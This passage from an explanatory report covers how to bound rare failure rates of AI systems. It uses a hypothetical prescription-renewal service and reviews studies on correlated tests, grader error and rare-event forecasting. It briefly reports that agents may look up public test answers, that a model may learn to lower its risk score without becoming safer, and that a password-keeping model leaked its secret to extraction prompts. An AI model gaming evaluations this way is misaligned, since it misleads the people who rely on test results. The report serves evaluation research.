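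Actual correlations vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.26 between results from the same prompt. With about 20 results per prompt, its 2,400 results were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between four versions of the same question was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. Because each group had only four questions, the 544 questions were still equivalent to between 340 and 430 independent ones.

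Reports often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful one. In nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and cases, and none with information about how the cases were related. That relationship matters because a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the model's last reply, count as a single trial.

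Even a slight suspicion that failures are related can greatly raise the failure rate an assessor has to allow for. Salako and Zhao consider software that may fail more often just after it has failed, as a car might make several mistakes in a row in sudden fog. They calculate the weakest claim an assessor can defend given a few stated beliefs. In one example, software that certainly has some faults passes 100,000 tests without a failure. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 21,000 if the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that failures are positively correlated.

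Perfectly correlated tests would amount to a single test, however many the team ran. In some cases, a longer clean run lowers confidence in the software. Imperfect software becomes less likely to pass every test if the tests are sound, but a clean record remains just as likely if the tests were too easy or whoever judged them missed the failures. A few failures can help because they show that the test can produce and detect them.

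These are worst-case figures, and 1 in 10 is not a sensible estimate for software with such a record. But they show that after a long clean run, checking the test is better than extending it. The renewal team can reduce the more ordinary kind of correlation by taking one request from each of 6,000 patients.

### Graders that miss failures

If the pharmacist who grades the test misses 20% of wrong doses, the bound after 6,000 clean requests rises to 3 / (6,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 1,600, and the team would need 7,500 clean requests to get back to 1 in 2,000. If the requests also come from only 300 patients, the design effect raises the bound to 1 in 550, which allows about 360 wrong doses a year against a budget of 100.

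Graders also mark some correct decisions as failures. If the pharmacist does this for 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, the results will include about six false failures, while a service exactly at the limit would produce only three real ones. A second pharmacist who checks every reported failure can remove most of the false ones, but won't find failures the first one missed, because nobody rechecks the cases that passed.

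Kelly and colleagues also rechecked only the answers marked wrong. They used a Google model to grade the answers and an Anthropic model to recheck the failures, about 3% of which were possibly right. This suggests that few of the failures were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

To estimate that number, the renewal team can plant known wrong doses among the test requests and count how many the pharmacist reports. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. They should also include errors of each grade, since a pharmacist may notice nearly every dangerous dose and still miss many smaller mistakes.

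A model can fail a test question because the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and finds that the official answers to 16 of them are incorrect or physically impossible. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks from their study. Without them, the agents' accuracy rose and their stated confidence matched their results better, because the faulty key had marked some correct answers wrong and made the agents look overconfident.

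Many testers now have an AI model grade each case several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that the design effect applies to these repeated judgments too. If a model's judgments of a case have a correlation of 0.5, five of them provide only as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judgments. Repetition reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

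### Small groups hidden in the total

Suppose 120 of the 6,000 test requests are for one rare drug, and none of them produces an error. The upper bound on the error rate for that drug is 3/120, or 2.5%. If the drug makes up the same share of real requests, patients will ask for it 4,000 times a year, and up to 100 of those requests could result in a wrong dose.

The overall bound of 1 in 2,000 is still correct, since it also allows 100 wrong doses a year, but all 100 could go to patients on this one drug.

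Wiesbrock gives an example in which the true rates are known. A train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 1 case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin in 1 case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in 2 cases in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the train misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. As with the patients on blood thinners, the limit has to apply to each group separately.

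To show a rate below 1 in 2,000 for the rare drug alone, the team needs 6,000 error-free requests for it, more than the service receives in a year. The same evidence for 50 drugs would take 300,000. The team should therefore choose a few groups before the test, favouring those with a specific reason for concern, such as a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one. It can test extra requests from these groups and reweight the results to get the overall rate. For the remaining groups, it should publish the number of cases next to the error rate, so that nobody mistakes 120 error-free requests for proof that a drug is safe to include.

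### Cases the developers have already used

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the answers. This makes the error rate look too low, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If 1,500 of the 6,000 test requests were also in the training data, the safest correction is to leave them out, which raises the bound to 1 in 1,500. The buyer often can't do this, because developers of general-purpose models rarely disclose everything they trained on. Agents with internet access may also look up the answers to a public test.

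Tuning causes a similar problem even if the model never trains on the test cases. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the service on the same 6,000 requests and keep the one with the fewest failures. If every version fails at exactly the limit of 1 in 2,000, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one shows none is as high as 64%, though it is lower if the versions tend to fail on the same requests. The version they keep looks safer than it is because its low failure count is partly luck.

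The best protection is to test on requests that arrived after the developers finished training and tuning. Someone else should hold these requests, and the developers should get only one attempt. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private for this reason. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such private tests.

### A system or a use that changes

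A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, and suppliers sometimes change versions without the customer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested the old model and made no changes to its software would have started getting answers from the new one.

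A model's error rate also depends on its settings. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right on 92% of question groups at its highest reasoning setting, but on only 74% at its cheaper, low setting. The team should fix both the version and the settings in its contract, and treat a change to either as a new system until it has tested the change.

An update may raise or lower the service's error rate, and so may a change in its users. If the service is quick and popular, patients with recent changes in treatment may start using it instead of calling their doctor. In the earlier example, increasing their share from 10% to 20% would raise the rate of wrong doses from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 930, even though the service would be the same. The team can estimate such effects in advance by reweighting its old results. But when new medical advice changes the right dose, the old results no longer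 apply and the team needs new test cases. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, and the team also has to monitor the service after release.

### What repetition reveals

Testers who try each request once can't distinguish a service that always fails on the same 1 request in 2,000 from one that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing on any request. Suppose the service renews prescriptions, each patient makes the same request once a month, and a failure means a wrong dose. Both services give the same number of wrong doses on average, but random failures reach more patients. If the failures are fixed, 1 patient in 2,000 gets a wrong dose every month until someone notices, whereas if they are random, about 1 patient in 170 gets at least one wrong dose within a year.

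Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, studied such differences in AI agents. Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their tasks were the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench without known errors and 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Besides running each task five times, the researchers tried reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults in the software the agents used, and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results, they calculated twelve measures:

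| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Success despite software faults; despite changed formats; despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how severe the violations are |

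One measure of whether an agent's outcomes are the same each time is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time and never the others scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving any task scores 0.04 over many runs. Both succeed equally often, but the first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and stop assigning them to it.

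Reliability had improved far less than accuracy, and most of the improvement came on the airline tasks, with hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Most handled software faults well, yet many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, though, it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a team needs in order to send doubtful cases to a person.

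The researchers' safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. Averaging that with the other three properties would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, so the researchers are right to leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. But their severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 make the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest. The renewal team, which considers a hospital stay as bad as 10,000 needless referrals, would need a much steeper scale.

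The study also used only one software set-up for each set of tasks, and an AI model judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Most importantly for a buyer, an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks without a failure would still have an upper bound of about 11% on its failure rate. Running each task five times gives 130 results, but runs of the same task are too closely related to count as separate cases. The study gives good evidence about how agents differ, but no evidence that any of them meets a limit like 1 in 2,000.

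*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model's repeated tries at a question can be strongly correlated. The five best models averaged 86% when all sixteen answers to a question had to be correct. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the average would be about 61%. The actual figure is higher because the models' errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9% of the time, so asking it again hardly helped.

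Rewording a question revealed more than repeating it. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the question groups with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four wordings and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one wording would usually have missed the problem. Single-try accuracy also understated the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

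Nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure, because each person answered a question only once. If their errors were independent, people who score 91% would get all sixteen answers right only about a fifth of the time, so a buyer should not compare the 91% with the models' 86%.

If the renewal team can have pharmacists judge 6,000 decisions, it should test 6,000 different requests once, not 1,200 requests five times, because new requests provide more information about the error rate than repeated ones. It can still run all 6,000 a second time with little extra work, because an ordinary program can compare the two sets of decisions and the pharmacists only have to look at those that changed.

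## Error rates too low to test directly

The renewal service's limit for grave failures is 1 in 200,000. To confirm it by counting alone, the team would need 600,000 cases without a grave failure, many more than it can judge. Some systems have far stricter limits.

### The limit of testing

Aviation allows a system at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why a limit this strict is reasonable for a fleet. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Over that time, a system that just meets the limit has about a 1-in-10 chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

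Nobody can show by testing that a system meets this limit. The rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, 30 times the working life of the whole fleet. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see even one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight:

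| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers could rarely run more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally handles few cases. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which is the slow part of testing the renewal service.

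Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. A person who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours. The chance that it survives a further *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

By this reasoning, after handling 6,000 requests without a grave failure, the renewal service has about a 3% chance (6,000 / 206,000) of handling next year's 200,000 without one.

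Developers might hope to do better by repairing each fault they find and projecting the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini tried this with failure records from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

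Butler and Finelli projected how long it would take to reach aviation's target by finding and fixing bugs. In one experimental program, removing bugs had cut the share of inputs that caused a failure from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

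The best-known calculation of this kind for AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the record of American drivers in 2013 as their baseline: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 driverless cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, which adds up to about 22 million miles a year. All the results use 95% confidence:

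| What the test has to do | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Show that cars 20% safer than people really are safer | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

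The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the human death rate. It holds only if nobody dies during the test, although cars exactly as safe as human drivers would kill three people on average over that distance.

With *x* deaths, the 95% range extends roughly 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate on either side. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the testers therefore need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

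For the third calculation, Kalra and Paddock assumed that the cars actually kill 20% fewer people per mile. After 5 billion miles, the test would have a 50% chance of showing an improvement. After the 11 billion miles in the table, the chance would be 80%.

These figures depend heavily on how safe the cars are. If the cars were 5% safer than people, the same test would take 215 billion miles. If they killed 80% fewer people, about 580 million miles would be enough, because a large difference is easier to detect, but the imagined fleet would still need 26 years to drive them. The calculation also understates the difficulty by treating the human death rate as known and fixed, when it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

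Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release. Today's fleets are much larger than 100 cars, but they drive most of their miles after release, when any deaths are no longer part of a test. Anyone who needs an answer before release has to add another kind of evidence, along with the assumptions it requires.

### Using what the team already believes

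The 3% chance of a clean year applies to a team that knew nothing about the service beforehand. In practice, the team may know that a short piece of ordinary code blocks every medicine on a list of dangerous ones, and that inspectors have checked this code line by line. Suppose this evidence makes the team 90% sure that the service can't cause a grave failure.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how to turn such a belief into a prediction. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question, and *q* its failure rate if it does have one. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is

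*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

This never falls below *p*, however large *n* becomes. A well-founded belief that the software has no such fault can therefore justify confidence in a fleet over its whole life, which a belief that the failure rate is merely low can't do.

The difficulty is that nobody knows *q*. *Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by using whichever value gives the worst prediction. After *r* clean cases, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is

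[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *n*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

The worst value of *q* is low enough that the test would probably miss it, but high enough to do serious harm. For the renewal service, with *p* = 0.9, *r* = 6,000 and *n* = 200,000, it is about 1 in 55,000. A service with that rate has a 90% chance of passing the test, and its errors then put three or four patients in hospital every year. With this value, the formula gives a 91% chance of a year without a grave failure.

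The result depends mostly on the starting belief:

| Belief that the service can't cause a grave failure | Chance of a clean year, before any test | After 6,000 clean cases | After 200,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

A test of 6,000 requests adds very little, so the team's case depends on whether anyone should accept the 90%. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) use the record of earlier products from the same development process.

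A developer's past successes rarely justify much confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all of a developer's last *n* products succeeded, and nothing else is known, the next one has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%. Even that is generous, because a product that hasn't failed yet may still contain a fault.

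Zhao and colleagues point out that it is easier to believe software is perfect if its design is simple enough for the developers to have got it right. The code that blocks a list of medicines may be simple enough, but a trained model that decides whether a medicine still suits a patient is not. The team can therefore claim 90% only if the simple code would stop every grave error the model could make, and a list of dangerous medicines probably won't cover all of those errors.

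A system can also have a high chance of a clean year and still exceed the limit. In the worst case, the team's remaining 10% of doubt all falls on an error rate just above 1 in 200,000, which a short test can hardly distinguish from zero. The team would then need about 150,000 clean cases to be 95% sure that the rate is below the limit. That is a quarter of 600,000, but still more than the team can judge.

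Rushby and colleagues suggest a more practical use of the method. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more. Regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months with a small number of aircraft, and those months then provide evidence for the next six. In the renewal example, a 90% belief and 6,000 clean cases give a 97% chance that the next 6,000 are clean too. That supports a small release much better than it supports a full year.

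### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Patients on blood thinners make 2,000 of the 200,000 yearly requests, so a random test of 6,000 includes only about 60 of theirs. If grave failures are concentrated among them, the team can test thousands of these requests and then correct for having chosen them. This is called *importance sampling*. Each failure counts with a weight:

Weight = share of such cases in real use / share of such cases in the test

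The arithmetic is the same as for the dog and cat pictures, but here the testers unbalance the test on purpose. Suppose the team draws half of its 6,000 requests from patients on blood thinners and half from all patients. The test then has about 3,030 blood-thinner requests. These make up 1% of all requests in normal use but 50.5% of the test, so each gets a weight of 1% / 50.5%, or about 0.02. If 30 of them end in a grave failure, this group adds an estimated 30 × 0.02 / 6,000, or about 1 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate. A random test of 6,000 requests to the same service would more likely than not have found no failures in this group.

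Importance sampling is therefore very good at exposing a bad service, but it is harder to use to show that a service is good. With 12,000 clean requests from patients on blood thinners, the team could show that this group adds at most 1 in 400,000 to the overall failure rate, which is half the limit. A random test would need 1.2 million requests to include that many from this group. But these requests provide no evidence about the other 99% of traffic, so the team also has to know that few grave failures occur there.

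A program can sometimes search for the conditions that cause failures. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone and a car braking to avoid the one ahead. For the car, they began with speeds and distances that would be safe if it could brake hard, then simulated a car with much weaker brakes. Their program learned roughly which starting conditions led to crashes and tested those heavily, while still drawing some cases from normal driving. They also derived an upper bound on the failure rate that accounts for the weights used to correct for this uneven sampling. For the car, the bound approached the true rate faster than ordinary counting did.

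This bound is less useful when the search finds nothing. If half of 6,000 cases come from normal operation and none fails, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 350 at 95% confidence, while the rule of three gives 1 in 2,000 for an ordinary test of the same size. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which explains the method for a wider audience, adds that the result holds only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the assumed mix of conditions is right.

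With language models, testers can apply the same idea to the answers. A model may give many answers to the same question, and only a few of them may be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from an altered version of the model, which failed more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

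The paper's estimates agreed with 10,000 direct samples per question, but this is little evidence that they are accurate for much rarer failures. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct counting. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which buyers of commercial services seldom have. It relies on an automated judge that sometimes makes mistakes. Harmless rewording of a question could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can't serve as the error rate for a whole deployment.

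The greatest danger is searching in the wrong place. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that when the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, most tests miss it entirely, and the few that find it give it so much weight that the estimate jumps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem: searches for inputs that trigger the rarest failures often find none, and the estimate drops to zero, which a buyer could easily mistake for proof of safety.

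Newer methods avoid building a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, watch answers as the model writes them and devote more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading for a failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divide a rare event into less rare steps. If 1 answer in 10 passes a first level of severity, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and 1 in 10 of those a third, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000, but testers only have to measure 1-in-10 events.

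Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers per estimate and no access to the models' internals. They studied answers that ran on far too long or repeated themselves, in twelve models, using prompts that a program assembled from random numbers. They say the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would see such answers. To use the method, the renewal team would also need a scale that rises steadily towards a grave failure, and a patient's record may not show that one decision is more dangerous than another.

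### Counting milder events

Another way to learn about rare disasters is to count milder events that happen more often. In the RAND table, the imagined fleet would need 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, but only two months without an injury to show the same for injuries.

Using injury rates to estimate death rates requires assuming that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. American drivers caused about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars halved the number of injuries but each injury was twice as likely to be fatal, the number of deaths would stay the same. This could happen if the cars avoided most low-speed collisions but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

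The milder events also need an accurate baseline. Many people never report small crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure. A driverless car can record every crash, however small, so comparing its log with police reports would make it look about twice as dangerous as it is.

The renewal team's bound on hospital stays from wrong doses also relies on a stand-in. The team got 1 in 200,000 from 6,000 clean requests by assuming that one wrong dose in 100 leads to a hospital stay. That ratio is uncertain. If it comes from 500 past wrong doses, five of which put a patient in hospital, its 95% upper bound is 2.1%, and the bound on hospital stays rises to 1 in 95,000. Confidence in this combined bound may be as low as 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds behind it could be wrong.

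Those 500 wrong doses were also the pharmacists' mistakes rather than the service's. The service may make fewer mistakes that anyone would notice at the counter and more that look plausible, which are more likely to reach the patient. The team should therefore follow up the service's own wrong doses as they occur and update the ratio.

### Extrapolating from close calls

A test in which nothing went wrong can still contain close calls. If a model would make a dangerous decision on one request in 1 out of 50 tries, and on another in 1 out of a billion, a tester who tries each once will probably see two correct answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has four steps:

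1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers or, for a specific output, calculate the probability from the model itself.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
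4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, *n*, and read off the score that only one query in *n* should exceed. Then convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. According to the theory, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern in which the logarithm of the share falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises.

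Suppose the renewal team tests 1,000 requests, and the line through the highest scores rises by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in the number of requests:

| Number of requests | Score of the riskiest one | Its chance of a grave failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 1 in 420 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1 in 58 |

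The test would almost certainly show no grave failure. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that the service gets dangerously wrong about once in every 58 tries. To predict the number of failures in a year, the team would have to add up the chances of failure for all the requests, because many small risks together can cause more failures than one large risk.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against large sets of queries that another model wrote. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of these worst-query forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

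The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. One reason for the large errors is that the line depends on only ten points. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the reliability of such methods depends on the number of extreme observations they use, not the size of the whole sample.

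Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast: the line stays straight far beyond the test, and the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be the riskiest. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for about 2,000 more, and it was too low by a factor of about 60.

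The second assumption fails in one of their own experiments, in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, no method of drawing the line can correct for their absence.

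Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its riskiest answers fall on the line. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so testers should check it with measurements not used in training.

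For the renewal service, extrapolation makes sense for errors that develop gradually, such as giving too little weight to an old blood test. A year's 200,000 requests are about 33 times the 6,000 in the test, a smaller step than the hundredfold one that Jones and colleagues checked. But the team can't use extrapolation to anticipate errors caused by an allergy that nobody recorded. The service would renew the medicine with complete confidence, and similar requests from patients without the allergy would look safe.

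### Asking less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that combining different kinds of evidence would raise the provable level of reliability by much. They described one alternative, which was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants took this approach. Assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers claimed, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to use separate safety mechanisms as well.

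The renewal team can apply the same rule. Its test supports a grave failure rate of 1 in 2,000, but its limit is 1 in 200,000. Unless the team can defend one of the assumptions above, it has to get the remaining hundredfold reduction from outside the model, by changing which requests the service decides or what happens to its decisions before they reach a patient.

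## Limiting which cases the system decides

The renewal team can partly close the gap between what its test supports and its limit for grave failures by having the model decide fewer requests. The team can exclude in advance some kinds of request where a failure would be grave, and the service can hand over others when its confidence in the answer is low.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit excludes a class of cases before they reach the model. For example, a bank can have a person approve every payment above €1,000, and a driverless taxi company can keep its cars off motorways. Ordinary code can enforce most such limits, so they don't depend on the model's output.

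Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI in the state's pilot can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled or addictive substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the company, Doctronic, chose 191 common drugs and left out injectables, stimulants, narcotics and antibiotics for short illnesses.

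To see what a limit can achieve, take the quick service described earlier, which failed the team's limits because it put two patients a year in hospital. Suppose both were on blood thinners. The team now sends all 2,000 of these patients' yearly requests straight to a pharmacist:

| | Decides all requests | Blood thinners excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 200,000 | 198,000 |
| Minor failures | 2,000 | 4,000 |
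| Serious failures | 100 | 100 |
| Grave failures | 2 | 0 |
| Units of harm | 32,000 | 14,000 |

The service gives up 1% of its work and cuts its harm by more than half, even if every excluded patient counts as a needless referral. It now meets all three limits and does less harm than the cautious service, which scored 18,000.

The table leaves out the pharmacists' own mistakes. If those mistakes put one excluded patient in hospital every two years, the total rises to 19,000 units. If they put two in hospital every year, the exclusion prevents no hospital stays and only adds 2,000 referrals.

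Excluding a larger group can do more harm than it prevents. In another earlier example, patients whose treatment had changed recently made 20,000 requests a year, and the service got 100 of them wrong. Each error does 199 units of harm on average, counting the wrong doses that lead to a hospital stay. Excluding the whole group would prevent 19,900 units of harm and cause 20,000. Nearly all of the referrals would be needless, twice as many as the minor limit allows. Delay can also harm patients. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah's Department of Commerce considers renewal delays a major cause of missed doses.

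The team should choose which cases to exclude by how much harm a failure could do, because its test results can't identify the dangerous groups. If the service fails gravely on 1 in 1,000 requests from patients on blood thinners, a random test with only about 60 of their requests has about a 6% chance of including even one such failure. Excluding these patients doesn't improve the statistical bound on the failure rate, which stays at about 1 in 2,000 with the remaining 5,940 clean requests. To argue for a lower rate, the team has to rely on a medical judgment that errors with the remaining drugs seldom put anyone in hospital.

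Cases can also slip past a fixed limit. A customer can split a large payment into twenty small ones, so the bank needs a limit on the daily total as well. A patient's record may omit the blood thinner that a hospital started last week. And a list of permitted drugs does not by itself prevent a bad combination of two drugs on it. In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

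### A rule for handing over uncertain cases

Within the permitted classes, the service can pass harder requests to a pharmacist. C. K. Chow, who worked on programs that read printed characters, published the standard rule for this in 1970. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) counts Chow's work among the first analyses of the trade-off between making errors and declining cases.

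Suppose the service's answer to a request has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong answer does *H* units of harm. If the service decides the request, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it hands the request over, someone spends time on it, at a cost of *c* units. Handing over is therefore better when

*p* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *H*

In the renewal example, a referral costs 1 unit. The service should refer a request if the chance of a serious failure is above 1 in 100 or the chance of a grave one is above 1 in 10,000.

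*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for any scale of harm, which is to hand over a case when even the best available answer has an expected harm greater than the cost of handing over. If a request carries several risks, their expected harms have to be added. A request with a 0.5% chance of a serious failure and a 0.006% chance of a grave one is below both thresholds, but its expected harm is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units, which exceeds the cost of handing over, so a pharmacist should see it.

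The loss from handing over a case also includes the mistakes of whoever receives it. If pharmacists give a wrong dose once in 1,000 requests and put four patients a year in hospital, their errors add 0.1 + 0.2 units per request. This raises the loss from 1 unit to 1.3, so the service should handle slightly more requests itself.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only estimates good enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But *The Data Replication Method* cites later work in which the rule performed poorly because the probabilities were badly estimated.

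### Errors against coverage

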